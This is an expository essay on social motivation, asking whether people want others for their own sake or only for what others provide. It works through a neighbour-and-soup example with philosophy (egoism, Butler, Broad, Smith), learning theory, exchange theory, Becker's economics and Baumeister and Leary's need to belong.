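# Do people want others, or only what others provide? Social motivation and the line between social and non-social wants

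## What it means to want another person's smile

Social motivation is the part of human motivation that concerns other people. It includes the wants for company, affection and approval, and the concern for how others fare. Philosophers, psychologists and economists disagree about whether these wants are a distinct kind. Perhaps people seek each other out only for what others provide, such as help, safety and pleasant feelings, and would be just as satisfied to get these from any other source. Or perhaps some wants have another person as their object, so that nothing else could satisfy them. This dispute overlaps with, but is distinct from, the older one about psychological egoism, the thesis that everyone ultimately pursues their own interest.

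The discussion uses one simple example throughout. Ana hears that her neighbour Ben has the flu. She makes soup, carries it to his door and hopes he will smile. Why does she want him to smile?

A woman who wants Ben to smile may want a favour. She is going away next month and needs somebody to feed the cat, and Ben is more likely to agree later if he smiles now. She may simply enjoy seeing him smile, as she enjoys looking at the sea. She may want his affection, and take the smile as a sign that she has it. She may want Ben to be well, and welcome the smile as a sign that he is. Or she may want a shared moment in which each is pleased and aware that the other is pleased.

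A real Ana probably has several of these wants at once, and an onlooker would see the same soup and smile whichever she had. People do act for the sake of smiles. *The Motivational Power of the Happy Face* describes studies by Yang and Urminsky in which the happy reaction participants expected from the other person strongly influenced which gift they chose. That finding fits all five readings.

### Ends, means and pleasures

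A final want is for something as an end, while an instrumental want is for something because it leads to something else one wants. If Ana wants the smile because she is looking for a cat-sitter, her want is instrumental. A want can also be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. So a want counts as final if it is at least partly for the thing itself.

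Some desires are for neither an end nor a means to one. The same entry describes "realizer" desires, which are desires for something that would be an instance of what one wants. Someone who wants to be civil might therefore not shout at the drunk under the window, because keeping quiet is itself a way of being civil. Ben's smile can similarly be part of the shared moment rather than a cause of it. It can also be only evidence of what Ana wants, as it is when she wants him to be well. Showing that Ana does not want the smile for itself therefore does not show that she wants it as a means to something non-social.

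Ana feels good when Ben smiles, but that doesn't show that she wanted his smile for the sake of the feeling. Many bad arguments about human motives assume that it does. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, credits the philosopher Bernard Williams with the relevant distinction, between "desiring the satisfaction of one's desire" and "desiring one's own satisfaction". Ana's desire is satisfied, in the first sense, when the thing she wants happens. Whether she then feels satisfied is a separate question, and so is whether she acted in order to feel that way. *The Truth in Psychological Egoism* uses the example of a cooked meal to distinguish people who are pleased to have helped from people who help in order to be pleased, and argues that ordinary observers can tell them apart. Defining self-interest as getting whatever one wants doesn't rescue egoism either. As the entry on egoism in the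 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this definition makes egoism trivially true, while its defenders meant it as a theory that observation could refute.

The glow does not refute the egoist either. Joseph Butler argued in 1726 that pleasure at getting a thing presupposes a desire for that thing, since otherwise a stone would be as nice to swallow as food. Many philosophers took this to finish off the idea that people ultimately want only pleasure. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson found the gap, which May sets out as a causal chain. Butler's observation gives us this much:

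desire that Ben smile → soup → smile → pleasure

The hedonist can accept all of it and add a link at the front:

final desire for pleasure → desire that Ben smile → soup → smile → pleasure

Pleasure at the end of the chain is what both accounts predict, so it cannot tell us what stood at the beginning.

Psychologists also distinguish liking, the pleasure a person takes in a thing, from wanting, the pull towards getting it. The evidence comes largely from rats. Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that the two can occur separately. Rats without a working dopamine reward system, which many researchers once thought produced pleasure, still seem to enjoy tastes. So Ana might feel drawn to Ben's door but get little pleasure when it opens, or she might delight in his smile without ever making an effort to see it.

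"Reward" is more confusing than either word. Strictly, a reward is the signal in a learner that strengthens whatever led to it, but people also use the word more loosely for the thing that triggers the signal. Neither use implies that anybody wants the thing as an end. Money, for example, strengthens behaviour, but most people want it for what it buys. If Ben's smile makes Ana more likely to bring soup again, the smile is a reward, but any of the five readings could still be correct.

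Two philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from this machinery. Carolyn Morillo identified the release of dopamine in the reward system with pleasure, and argued that this is what people ultimately want. Timothy Schroeder replied that the system's output is a learning signal and that pleasure is only one of its effects. On his theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive this kind of learning. That something can be anything, so Ana can desire Ben's recovery as well as her own comfort. The rat findings support Schroeder's narrower claim that reward and pleasure are distinct. But many philosophers find it odd to say that desire just is this learning mechanism, since a creature that can neither act nor feel could then have desires.

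### A social reward or an ordinary taste

In psychology, a smile is a standard example of a social reward, a reward that comes from other people. *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards* (Matyjek, Meliss and colleagues, 2020) lists smiles first among its examples, before praise and the thumbs-up. It also classes them as primary rewards, whose appeal is innate, like food and unlike money. The *Social Reward Questionnaire (SRQ)* groups smiling faces with sharing with a friend and being liked, and *Autistic traits modulate neural and behavioral responses to social vs nonsocial rewards* calls smiles "powerful reinforcers". By this usage, Ana's want is social because what she gets comes from a person.

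An economist may see nothing social in the same want. In economics, a social preference depends on what other people get, or on their actions or intentions, and not only on one's own payoff. If Ana just likes the sight of Ben smiling, the smile is something she consumes. She produces it with carrots, an hour of her time and some cooking skill, and an economist would model her taste for it in the same way as her taste for music. Her wish that Ben recover, however, is a social preference, because it depends on how things go for Ben. Yet that wish fits poorly in the psychologist's list of rewards, since his recovery is not something she receives from him.

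The two vocabularies therefore sort Ana's wants in nearly opposite ways, and results stated in one do not carry over to the other. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2025) survey the evidence and conclude that a large majority of people have social preferences of some sort and that a minority are purely self-interested. This does not tell us whether people enjoy company, because someone who is wholly selfish in the economist's sense could still long for other people's smiles.

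The border is unclear on both sides. Fehr and Charness also review concern for social image, which is a want about how others see oneself and is close to Ana's wish for affection. Matyjek and colleagues concede that their field has no clear definition of what makes a reward social. They argue that a smiling face on a screen rewards a participant only if the participant believes to some extent that the smile is a response to what he or she did. If they are right, what psychologists study as social reward is more like enjoying being smiled at than enjoying a view. But they offer this as an argument about how to design experiments, not as an experimental result.

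### Three senses of "reduces"

Someone who holds that social wants are "really" something else usually says that they reduce to non-social wants. The word covers three claims.

One claim, about origin, is that people learn social wants because smiles and company came along with food, warmth and relief from pain. Another, about content, is that a person who wants another's smile wants his or her own benefit. The last, about value, is that the brain compares all wants, social or not, on one scale.

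The claim about a single scale has the most direct laboratory support, at least as far as choices go. Heerey and Gilder (2019), in *The subjective value of a smile alters social behaviour*, put a price on smiles. Ninety students played a coin-guessing game against six photographed opponents. A win paid two pence. Unknown to the players, three of the opponents let them win 80% of the time and the other three 60%, whatever they guessed. Within each trio one opponent marked a win with a genuine smile, one with a polite smile, and one with a line of text. The students then chose which of two opponents to play, over all fifteen possible pairs. Heerey and Gilder modelled the probability of choosing the left-hand opponent as

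P(left) = e^θ / (1 + e^θ), with θ = β₁ × money + β₂ × genuine smile + β₃ × polite smile,

where "money" is the difference in expected winnings (0.4 pence a round between a generous opponent and a mean one) and each smile term is +1 if only the left-hand opponent smiles that way, −1 if only the right-hand one does, and 0 otherwise. The ratio β₂/β₁ is then the price of a genuine smile, in pence.

The value of smiles also depended on circumstances. Some students had first read, falsely, that a partner they expected to meet was not looking forward to meeting them. Heerey and Gilder had predicted that this rejection would make genuine smiles more valuable, but genuine smiles kept their value while polite ones lost some. The measure also seems to relate to behaviour outside the game. *The subjective value of genuine smiles guides real-world social behaviour* reports that people who valued photographed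 smiles more in laboratory tasks were faster to return a live partner's genuine smiles.

People could trade smiles for pennies even if different neurons handled the two, so these trades don't settle how the brain values them. Matyjek and colleagues describe an experiment in which money and praise-like feedback both activated the striatum, a hub of the reward system, particularly the part called the caudate nucleus. A later reanalysis found only a small correlation between the activity patterns for the two rewards, which suggests that some neurons there respond to both and others to just one. The brain may still value social and non-social rewards on a common scale, or it may have circuits dedicated to social value.

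Even if the scale is real, it does not follow that social wants are learned or selfish, because people can weigh a want against others whatever it is a want for. Suppose Ana was born with a concern for the people around her and wants Ben to get well for his own sake. She will still weigh his recovery against an evening's work, and if soup cost two hundred pounds, she would send a card instead.

The claim about origin can also be true by itself. Ana may have learned to care about neighbours because her parents rewarded kindness with sweets, but she may now want Ben to get better without wanting sweets in return. May makes a parallel point about evolution. The desire for water may exist only because it helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but it is still a desire for water. A want with this history also need not share a scale with hunger or greed. Michael Slote raised a complication in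 1964. A learned want may continue to depend on the rewards that produced it, so that it dies out once they stop. Slote thought such a want was instrumental all along. The fact that social wants were learned does not show whether they die out in this way.

The claim about content could also hold when the other two fail. Ana might have been born wanting the pleasant feeling that smiles give her, without having to learn to want it, and her brain might value that feeling in a circuit that plays no part in valuing food or money. She would still want something for her own benefit.

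### Broad's person alone in the universe

The claim about content needs finer categories than selfish and unselfish. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad supplied them in his 1950 essay *Egoism as a Theory of Human Motives*, which argues against egoism. He imagines a person alone in the universe and considers which desires that person could still have. These would include the desires to stay alive and to have pleasant experiences, which Broad calls self-confined. Other desires are about oneself but make no sense without other people, such as the desire for power over them. Broad calls these self-centred but not self-confined, and he includes the desire for affection among them. The remaining desires are other-regarding, meaning that they are mainly about the state of somebody else. They include malicious desires, such as the wish to see an enemy ruined, as well as kind ones.

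The test has to be about what a person has in mind, whether or not the other person exists. A castaway who wrongly believes that sailors are watching can want their admiration. May gives the example of a man who sees someone whose hair is on fire and wants to help, unaware that he is looking into a mirror. He thinks of his desire as being about another person, although no other person is there.

Applied to Ana, the scheme gives the following.

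| What Ana wants | What the smile is to her | Broad's class |
|---|---|---|
| A favour later | A means | Self-confined, if the favour serves only her own comfort |
| The sight of the smile | The end, or a means to pleasure | Self-confined if she is after the pleasure; otherwise hard to place |
| Ben's affection | A sign of it | Self-centred, not self-confined |
| Ben's recovery | A sign of it | Other-regarding |
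| A moment with Ben | A part of it | Self-centred at first sight, though the want is about both of them |

When Ana wants Ben to be fond of her, she is not wishing him any good, so her want is not altruistic. Yet she could not get what she wants in a world without other people, however much soup, money or sunshine it had. A want can therefore be about oneself and still be irreducibly about someone else as well. This is also why the debate over egoism cannot settle whether people want others or only what others provide. Egoism and altruism, as May defines them, could both be false, because people might ultimately want things other than anyone's benefit. Williams's example was a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party held in the cathedral. Wanting to be loved, or to be in someone's company, may be a much more common example.

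### Four views

There are four views of wants like Ana's, and a person may hold one view about some social wants and another about the rest.

- On the provision view, people want others as sources of goods that they could in principle have without them.
- On the basic-reward view, affection, approval and company are rewarding in themselves, and not because of what they lead to.
- On the other-regarding view, people sometimes want another person's good as an end.
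- On the relationship view, people want a particular person, or a relationship they share with that person, as an end, and not only the benefits it brings.

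## The view that people matter for what they provide

People work for money because of what it buys, and on the provision view, Ana values Ben's smile for much the same reason. Smiling people have fed her, helped her and forgiven her, so smiles have become attractive to her. She may not be thinking about what she will gain when she does something for Ben. Defenders of the view claim only that her attraction to smiles came from other goods and still depends on them, so it would fade if those goods stopped coming.

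### A tie that begins with feeding

John Dollard and Neal Miller tried to explain the earliest social want, the infant's want for its mother. EBSCO's *Neal E. Miller and John Dollard* recounts how the two Yale researchers combined learning theory with psychoanalysis in a 1950 book. In their account, a newborn wants relief from hunger, cold and pain, but does not want its mother as such. Because she is there almost every time relief arrives, the infant comes to welcome her face and voice and starts to cry for her when she leaves. Dollard and Miller called a motive acquired this way a learned drive.

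Fear shows how a person can learn a drive. EBSCO's *Neal E. Miller and John Dollard's S-R theory* describes how a harmless thing, such as a lift, begins to produce fear after it occurs together with pain. The fear pushes the person to act, and any action that reduces it, such as taking the stairs, becomes more likely next time. The person has learned a new motive, which then leads them to learn new behaviour. In a similar way, a baby might learn to want its mother because she is there when it gets milk.

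Milk alone can't explain an infant's attachment, since Harry Harlow's infant monkeys clung to a cloth figure that gave none. But a learning theorist can add other goods. *Cerebral cortex*, a set of course notes from UC Santa Barbara, includes gentle touch and play as well as milk, and describes the infant as growing fonder of its caregiver with each pleasant experience. A theorist can add more goods without changing the theory, as long as the infant could in principle get each one from another source, as it might get warmth from a blanket.

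### Approval as a kind of money

B. F. Skinner extended the idea from infants to adults in a 1953 textbook (reissued by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014). He called a reward a "reinforcer". If food regularly follows a light, the light becomes a reinforcer for a hungry pigeon, but it has little effect on one that has just eaten. A signal that has come before food, water, warmth and sex works more reliably, because the learner is nearly always short of one of them. Skinner called such a signal a generalized reinforcer, and his main example was money.

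In Skinner's account, attention, approval and affection also become rewarding because of what they lead to. People reward us only when they are attending to us, so we come to want their attention. They tend to reward only what they approve of, so a sign of approval is more rewarding still. Affection is stronger again, because someone who is fond of us is likely to supply many kinds of goods. A smile is rewarding as a sign of approval or affection. Skinner's later book *Verbal Behavior* (B. F. Skinner Foundation edition) describes approval as sometimes no more than a nod or smile from a person who usually supplies a variety of rewards.

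The comparison with money also helps explain why people are sometimes bad at getting affection. A worker knows how much his wage is and what it is for, but a smile is harder to read. A person who cannot tell whether he has pleased somebody will not learn well how to do it again. Because the reward comes irregularly, he may also keep trying for a long time without success. Skinner saw this persistence in children who struggle for attention, in lovers, and in artists who hope for their profession's approval.

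He thought it unlikely that these wants were innate. He argued that attention, approval and affection had existed in human society for too short a time, and varied too much between groups, for evolution to have produced a special sensitivity to them. This argument works well for medals and diplomas but poorly for smiles and affection, because mothers were caring for infants long before human societies existed.

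Skinner's proposed test of what a friendship is based on has lasted better. The test is whether a person seeks out a friend more when the friend supplies more of some good, and less when the friend supplies less. If so, we can be fairly sure that the person values the friend for that good.

### What should happen when the benefits stop

A simple learning rule makes the prediction exact. Let V be the value that a smile has for Ana, and r the value of whatever follows it. After each smile she corrects V by a fraction, α, of the difference between what she got and what she had come to expect:

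V ← V + α(r − V)

Suppose that a benefit worth 10 follows only eight smiles in ten. V tends to rise when it is below the average benefit and fall when it is above, so it ends up fluctuating around 0.8 × 10 = 8. With α = 0.1, a smile worth 8 rises to 8.2 if the benefit follows and falls to 7.2 if it does not. The falls are four times as large as the rises but a quarter as common, so they cancel out on average.

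Suppose Ana moves to a town where people smile at her but do nothing else. Each smile reduces V by a tenth, so after n smiles V is 8 × 0.9ⁿ. That is 4.7 after five smiles, 2.8 after ten and about 1 after twenty. If smiles have value only because they have led to other rewards, a person who keeps receiving smiles but gets nothing else from them should gradually stop caring about them.

Under this rule, V doesn't change while a person receives neither smiles nor benefits. A lonely man's longing for a friendly face is therefore not evidence against the provision view, though people often cite it as such.

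If the prediction failed, a small α could explain why the value of a smile persisted, but only if that value had also built up slowly, because the same fraction governs both changes. With α = 0.01, a smile would still be worth about 6.5 after twenty disappointments, but Ana would have needed about seventy smiles to get halfway to 8. A taste that children pick up quickly and adults hardly ever lose would therefore count against the rule. A defender could give gains and losses separate learning rates, but then the speed of learning would no longer predict the speed of forgetting.

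Skinner knew that the evidence was mixed. A light paired with food quickly loses its effect on a pigeon once the food stops, but generalized reinforcers such as approval and money can keep working after they no longer bring other rewards. People seek approval for its own sake, and a miser may starve rather than spend his money.

The value persists partly because many kinds of benefit support it. Suppose the 8 in Ana's case comes from four kinds of benefit, each contributing 2 on average. If her neighbours stop lending her tools, V drops towards 6 and stays there. A smile would lose all its value only if friendly people stopped doing anything for each other, which hardly anyone ever experiences. The rarity of such cases protects the theory from refutation at least as much as it supports it. Having many kinds of benefit also doesn't explain the miser, who prefers his coins to the food that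 was supposed to give them their value.

### Learned rewards as ends

If Ana has learned to value smiles, she might now want them as a means or as an end. An experiment on rats separates these possibilities. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes how Parkinson and colleagues first taught rats that a cue came before sugar water. They then gave the rats sugar water with lithium chloride, a chemical that makes animals associate the food with sickness and stop wanting it. Finally, they let the rats press a lever that produced the cue but no sugar. A rat that wanted the cue only as a step towards sugar would have had no reason to press. The rats pressed anyway, and Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end for them.

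The learning rule predicts this too. The sickness lowered the value of the sugar, but the rats had not yet seen the cue lead to anything bad, so the cue kept its value. Rigoli describes a similar lag in an experiment by Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. When they were full, they pressed just as often as hungry rats, as long as no food came. Once the lever delivered food again and they tasted it while full, they soon stopped pressing.

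A learned reward and an instrumental want behave differently. If Ana wants Ben's smile only because it may get her a cat-sitter, she should stop wanting it as soon as her sister offers to take the cat. If she has learned to find smiles rewarding, her sister's offer will make no immediate difference, and the appeal of smiles will wear off only over many encounters, if at all. Until then she wants the smile for its own sake, however she came to want it. A defender of the provision view who relies on learning must therefore also rely on that appeal fading, and lever-pressing in a single test doesn't show how long the cue would have kept its appeal.

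Rigoli does not trace every social want to other rewards. He counts bonding and collaboration with adults among the innate motives, because very young children seek them in every culture researchers have investigated. He also describes how a person can adopt someone else's goal without having benefited from it. For example, a girl who sees her brother crave applause might start to crave it herself before it has brought her anything.

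*Liking for persons as a function of incentive and drive during acquisition* (Lott and Bright, 1970) reports the human experiment closest to the theory. Sixty first-graders played a game, either before or after lunch, that paired photographs of strangers with desirable or undesirable snacks. If people become attractive by association with goods, the children should have preferred the strangers paired with the desirable snacks. Lott and Bright found this preference only when there was a contrast between good and bad snacks.

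That is a problem for the simple learning rule, which predicts that a face paired with a good snack should gain more value whether or not there are also bad snacks. The children seem to have judged the snack they got against the others available. The experiment also gives the provision view only limited support, since a child can like a face in a photograph without wanting that person's company. Lott and Lott (1972), in *The Power of Liking*, went further and treated liked people as learned rewards in their own right, so that a friend's presence could strengthen behaviour as a snack does.

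### Expectations and alternatives

In the social exchange theory that John Thibaut and Harold Kelley set out in 1959, a person compares the outcome of a relationship, meaning its rewards minus its costs, with two standards. Whether the person is satisfied depends on how the outcome compares with the comparison level, which is the outcome the person has come to expect from past relationships and from watching other people's. Whether the person stays depends on how it compares with the comparison level for alternatives, which is the best outcome available elsewhere, including life alone.

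Suppose Ana gets rewards worth 12 from knowing Ben and has costs of 4, so her outcome is 8. Her last neighbours taught her to expect 10, so she is a little disappointed in him. But the best she could do elsewhere is 5, so she keeps seeing him. If a friendlier couple moved in upstairs and offered her 9, she would start to spend her evenings with them, even though Ben had not changed. The theory can therefore explain why people stay in some relationships that make them unhappy and leave others that don't.

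Matyjek and colleagues cite exchange theory to support the idea that people process social and non-social rewards in a similar way, since the theory applies the same calculation to both. However, the theory does not limit what counts as a reward. It can include Ben's affection as well as his help with the shelves, so someone who thinks affection is rewarding in itself can accept the whole calculation. The provision view adds the assumption that what Ben offers can be compared with what the couple upstairs offer, and that his being Ben adds nothing further. Whether people do treat their partners as replaceable is a question for experiments.

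The economist Gary Becker gave the exchange a budget. Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, recalled that Jeremy Bentham had listed a good name, and being on good terms with others, among the basic pleasures, and that economists had lost sight of such things as their theory became more rigorous. Becker brought them back as inputs. In his model a person produces what she ultimately wants, such as distinction, out of the goods she buys, x, and the characteristics of other people, R, such as their respect for her. Some of this respect, D, is there without any effort on her part. The rest, h, she has to obtain, so R = D + h. If she has a money income I, and the prices of goods and respect are pₓ and pᵣ, her budget is

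pₓx + pᵣh = I

and, since h = R − D,

pₓx + pᵣR = I + pᵣD.

Becker called the right-hand side her social income. It consists of her money and the value of the goodwill she starts with.

Suppose Ana has £100 a week, each unit of her neighbours' respect costs her £5, and she would have eight units if she did nothing. Her social income is £140, which is her £100 plus the £40 worth of respect she already has. If she likes to divide it equally between her own goods and respect, she wants £70 worth of respect, so she spends £30 a week on soup and other kindnesses for her neighbours.

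If the neighbours become friendlier, Ana gets twelve units of respect without trying. Her social income rises to £160, she wants £80 worth of respect, and she needs to spend only £20. If her pay doubles instead, her social income is £240 and she spends £80. Ana therefore becomes less generous when her neighbours are friendlier, and when her pay rises, her generosity rises by a larger proportion than her pay. Becker derived both patterns in general terms and showed how to use information on incomes and gifts to estimate how much a person's social environment is worth to them.

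Becker's model applies to more than the provision view, although it looks like the purest form of that view because it treats other people as inputs. Becker used the same equations for a person who cares about a spouse, where R stands for what the spouse consumes, and for envy, where R has a negative value and people will pay to reduce it. Ana's budget therefore looks the same whether she is spending money to gain Ben's respect or to help him recover.

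### People as means to goals

In *A People-as-Means Approach to Interpersonal Relationships*, Edward Orehek, Amanda Forest and Nicole Barbaro defend a modern form of the provision view for close relationships, in which people are means to one another's goals. A friend contributes time, knowledge, skills, money, emotional support and encouragement. They propose that research on goal pursuit can therefore explain how people think and feel about each other. A person should feel warmer towards someone who is useful for a goal that matters now, and cooler once the goal is met or somebody else serves it better. Consistent with this, Gráinne Fitzsimons and James Shah reported in 2008 that people with a particular goal on their minds felt closer to friends who helped them with it.

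In *When People Serve as Means to Goals*, Orehek and Forest argue that relationships are satisfying when each partner feels useful to the other's important goals and finds the other useful too. This mutual usefulness makes the account less bleak than its name suggests. They add that helping is gratifying. As with Ana's pleasure at the smile, the gratification doesn't show what the helper wanted. If Ana wants Ben's goals to go well, he is more than a means to hers.

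The word "goal" is also broad. Flinders University's *Is this a helpful way to think about relationships?* (2018), a sympathetic summary, includes psychological goals as well as practical ones such as getting a degree. A friend who explains statistics is plainly a means to a degree. If Ana's goal is to be close to Ben, he is a means to it only in the way a song is a means to hearing that song. As the list of goals grows, the theory covers more relationships, but we learn less from it about whether people want each other for something else.

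A more ambitious proposal comes from debates about machine learning. An agent learning in a complicated world gets few rewards to guide it, so it does better if it also wants influence over its surroundings, whatever it later uses that influence for. Researchers call this influence empowerment. In the simplest case, where each course of action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations the agent could bring about. Someone who could bring about eight situations has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, and a friend who makes another eight possible adds one bit.

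Some writers argue that human status-seeking grows out of a drive for influence. On this view, a child who wants influence learns that others do what popular children ask, just as it learns that shops accept money, and it needs no separate instinct to seek status or money. Skinner similarly held that prestige is rewarding only insofar as it guarantees how other people will act, and that control over the physical world becomes rewarding because so many goods depend on it. He allowed that some of the pleasure in control might be innate, as when a baby shakes a rattle.

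Opponents of the proposal object that people sometimes sacrifice everything else they want for revenge, which a drive for influence ought to discourage. Its defenders reply that revenge is simply planning done by an angry person, and that the anger is innate. They also accept that empathy is partly innate, and they trace affection and generosity to it. So by their own account, the drive for influence might explain why Ana wants to be important on her street, but not why she is fond of Ben.

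### Communal relationships and external reasons

Most people find it easier to think of a colleague as a means to an end than a friend as one. *Objectification at Work* notes that LinkedIn calls its users connections while Facebook calls them friends, and proposes that people treat one another more like objects at work than elsewhere. Anyone who holds that every relationship is an exchange of benefits has to explain why colleagues and friends seem different.

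Margaret Clark and Judson Mills answered that different relationships have different rules for giving. In what they called an exchange relationship, people give a benefit in return for one they have received or expect. In a communal relationship, they give because the other person needs something, and the gift creates no particular debt. Clark and Mills found that repaying a favour promptly made a person more attractive to somebody who wanted an exchange relationship and less attractive to somebody who wanted a communal one. If Ben repaid Ana for her soup with a five-pound note, he would be perfectly fair to her, but she would probably be hurt.

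Exchange theorists reply that Ana has lost something. A neighbour who settles his debts at once owes her nothing further, whereas a friend who will help whenever she needs it could be worth much more to her than a pot of soup. Ana can infer from the five-pound note that Ben does not want the more valuable arrangement. Friends who keep no accounts may therefore be exchanging benefits over a longer period, and keeping no accounts may be the best way to attract partners who will do the same.

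This is a good answer for friends with a long future, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any kindness could eventually benefit the giver. Cases where the friendship has no future are more informative. A woman who nurses a dying friend cannot expect the friend to return the help. The exchange theorist can still say that she gains a reputation for loyalty, or that she enjoys helping. Researchers can test the reputation explanation by seeing whether she nurses the friend as carefully when nobody will know. The enjoyment explanation raises the problem that Butler's critics found, since she may enjoy helping because she wanted her friend to be comfortable.

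In 1980 Clive Seligman, Russell Fazio and Mark Zanna applied research on intrinsic motivation, the motivation to do something for its own sake, to dating couples. Psychologists had found that students paid to solve puzzles, and children led to expect a reward for playing, could afterwards show less interest in the activity. The usual explanation is that people notice the reward and conclude that they were acting for its sake. When Seligman, Fazio and Zanna drew people's attention to their external reasons for being with a partner, those people reported less love.

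A crude version of the provision view implies the opposite result, since a reminder of what a partner brings should make the partner more appealing. The exchange theorist can answer that the experiment changed what people were thinking about when they described their feelings, but could not change the reasons that had brought the couples together. An internal reason also isn't necessarily unselfish. A man who is with his girlfriend because she makes him laugh has an internal reason, but he still gets a benefit from her. In the experiment, thinking about what parents or friends made of the match may have distracted people from better benefits like this one.

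So the result is evidence against the idea that people love their partners for external advantages, but not against the idea that they love them for the pleasure of their company. It does show that people do not regard the two as interchangeable. Charitable giving shows a similar pattern. *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior* reports three experiments with 2,203 adults and a fundraising campaign among 22,468 alumni. Drawing attention to an incentive increased giving more when people had little motivation to help than when they had a lot. Giving to charity differs from loving a partner, but the pattern suggests that some donors already had a reason to give that the incentive did not supply. A learning theorist would say that past rewards created that reason too, and would then have to show that it fades when the rewards stop.

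## The view that affection and approval are basic rewards

On the basic-reward view, people can enjoy being liked the way a child can enjoy sugar, without first learning that it leads to something else. Ana may well have learned that people who like her lend her tools and feed her cat, but she would want Ben's affection even if affection had never brought her anything else.

### Smith on being loved and deserving it

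In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith wrote that nature gave people an "original desire to please" and made the approval of others agreeable to them "for its own sake". He didn't think this desire was enough to make people fit for society, because somebody who wants only approval will settle for seeming kind. So he described a second desire. People want "not only to be loved, but to be lovely", meaning that they want to deserve love.

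Suppose Ana buys the soup from a shop, and Ben, who thinks she made it, praises her cooking. Smith would expect the praise to give her little pleasure, since Ben is praising someone else's cooking. He compared this to complimenting a woman who wears make-up on her complexion. He knew that some people enjoy such praise, but he attributed this to vanity. Conversely, a person who has behaved well can be content even if nobody finds out, because she can imagine how people would regard her if they knew.

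Undeserved blame hurts far more than undeserved praise pleases. Smith thought this was partly because pain is sharper than pleasure, and partly because people believe us when we turn down credit but may not when we deny a crime. His example was Calas, an innocent man whom a court in Toulouse put to death for the murder of his son. At the end Calas seemed to mind the disgrace more than the execution, even though a good name could no longer be useful to him, only to his family.

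Smith's two desires depend on other people to different degrees. Ana can have approval only if somebody approves of her, but she can satisfy her wish to deserve it by judging herself as a fair onlooker would. Smith also thought that the love of praise comes largely from the love of deserving it, because praise reassures us that we have judged ourselves correctly. To that extent, Ana enjoys Ben's smile as evidence about her own conduct. Only the rest of her pleasure, which comes from the "original" desire, supports the basic-reward view.

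### The need to belong

In *The Need to Belong*, Baumeister and Leary (1995) reviewed decades of psychological research and argued that people have a fundamental need for lasting relationships. In their view, people need frequent contact with the same few others, which should be pleasant or at least free of conflict, and they also need to believe that these others care about them and will go on caring. Baumeister and Leary expected that chatting with friendly strangers would not be enough, because it lacks lasting concern, and that neither would having a devoted brother overseas with whom one has little contact.

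They proposed nine criteria for a fundamental motive and looked for evidence on each.

| Criterion | Evidence that Baumeister and Leary cite |
|---|---|
| It takes effect in most conditions | Boys whom researchers assigned at random to new groups quickly became loyal to them |
| It affects emotion | New bonds bring pleasure, and divorce usually brings distress even to those who wanted it |
| It directs thinking | People sort new information by relationship, and store facts about familiar people person by person |
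| Frustrating it does harm | Physical illness, mental illness and suicide are more common among people without close ties |
| People act to satisfy it, and ease off once they have enough | People with partners do less to find new relationships, and women in prison form pretend families |
| Everybody has it | People in every society belong to small face-to-face groups |
| It does not derive from another motive | Bonds form without material advantage, and the brain's own opioids seem to play a part in them |
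| It affects many kinds of behaviour | People conform, make excuses and manage the impression they give in ways that help others accept them |
| It matters outside psychology | Social ties do more than beliefs to determine who joins and leaves religious groups |

In a society that uses money, the desire for money would meet nearly all of these criteria, though nobody thinks it is innate. People think about money a great deal, feel awful when they lose it, and are more often ill when they have none. The desire for it influences nearly everything they do, and historians rely on it to explain events. The case for a basic need therefore depends mostly on the seventh criterion, that the motive does not derive from another. Baumeister and Leary concede that this is probably the least well supported part of their theory, since it is hard to show that a motive is not derived. Gabriel (2021), in *Reflections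 on the 25th Anniversary of Baumeister and Leary's Seminal Paper*, credits them with having "changed the face of social psychology", but a theory can be influential without that evidence.

Baumeister and Leary's best evidence on this point comes from bonds that people form in bad circumstances. If others became attractive only by association with pleasant things, people who suffered together should like each other less. Latané and colleagues found in 1966 that participants who received electric shocks together tended to like each other more than participants who received none, though the effect was significant only among firstborns. Elder and Clipp studied veterans of the Second World War and found the strongest ties, forty years later, among men whose units had been in heavy combat and had lost comrades. Baumeister and Leary acknowledge that a learning theorist could reply that company reduces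 fear, so people may come to associate their companions with relief. Soldiers in heavy combat also keep each other alive, which gives them an even better reason to value each other.

The experiments on groups are weaker evidence for this view than they seem. In some, people gave larger rewards to members of their own group even when a lottery had decided who belonged to it. But in an experiment by Rabbie and Horwitz, which the same review cites, randomly assigned participants preferred their own group only after one of the groups had won a transistor radio in a coin flip. Also, people who give more to their own group don't necessarily want its members to be fond of them.

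Baumeister and Leary also treat approval differently from affection. They describe approval as a prerequisite for forming and keeping bonds, which suggests that Ana wants Ben's approval because it may lead to his friendship. So their theory supports the basic-reward view of affection more than it supports Smith's claim that people want approval for its own sake.

Research on personality gives another reason to keep the two apart. Depue and Morrone-Strupinsky (2005) distinguish affiliation, the enjoyment of warm and close ties, from agency, which includes ambition and the enjoyment of leading others. The two traits vary independently, so a person can long for affection and care little about standing. *A neurobehavioral model of affiliative bonding* proposes that dopamine drives people to approach others and that opiates in the brain produce the reward of closeness, much like the distinction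 between wanting and liking. It also proposes that people differ in how much of this reward they can feel. If so, two people who received the same benefits from others might still value the same smile differently. The paper's human evidence for the role of opiates was preliminary.

### An innate drive or a lesson that everybody learns

Even if everyone wants to be liked, the want may not be innate. Children everywhere have similar brains, depend on adults, and find that good things happen when people like them, so they could all learn to want to be liked. Steven Byrnes calls this "convergent learning" in *Valence & Liking / Admiring*.

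Byrnes, who tries to work out which human drives are innate, strongly believes that the drive to be liked or admired is one of them. On his account, believing that somebody likes or admires us is rewarding in itself. He gives four reasons: children start seeking to be liked early in life, the drive develops reliably, its strength varies between people, and people generally cannot stop caring about being liked even when nothing else depends on it. He lists these reasons briefly and does not present data for them.

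A learning theorist can easily explain the first two. A baby who gets eight feeds a day has had about 700 by the age of three months. If a smile comes with each one, then even at a learning rate of 0.01, smiles will have gained nearly all their value by then. Reliable development is no harder to explain, because children who survive have had somebody to look after them.

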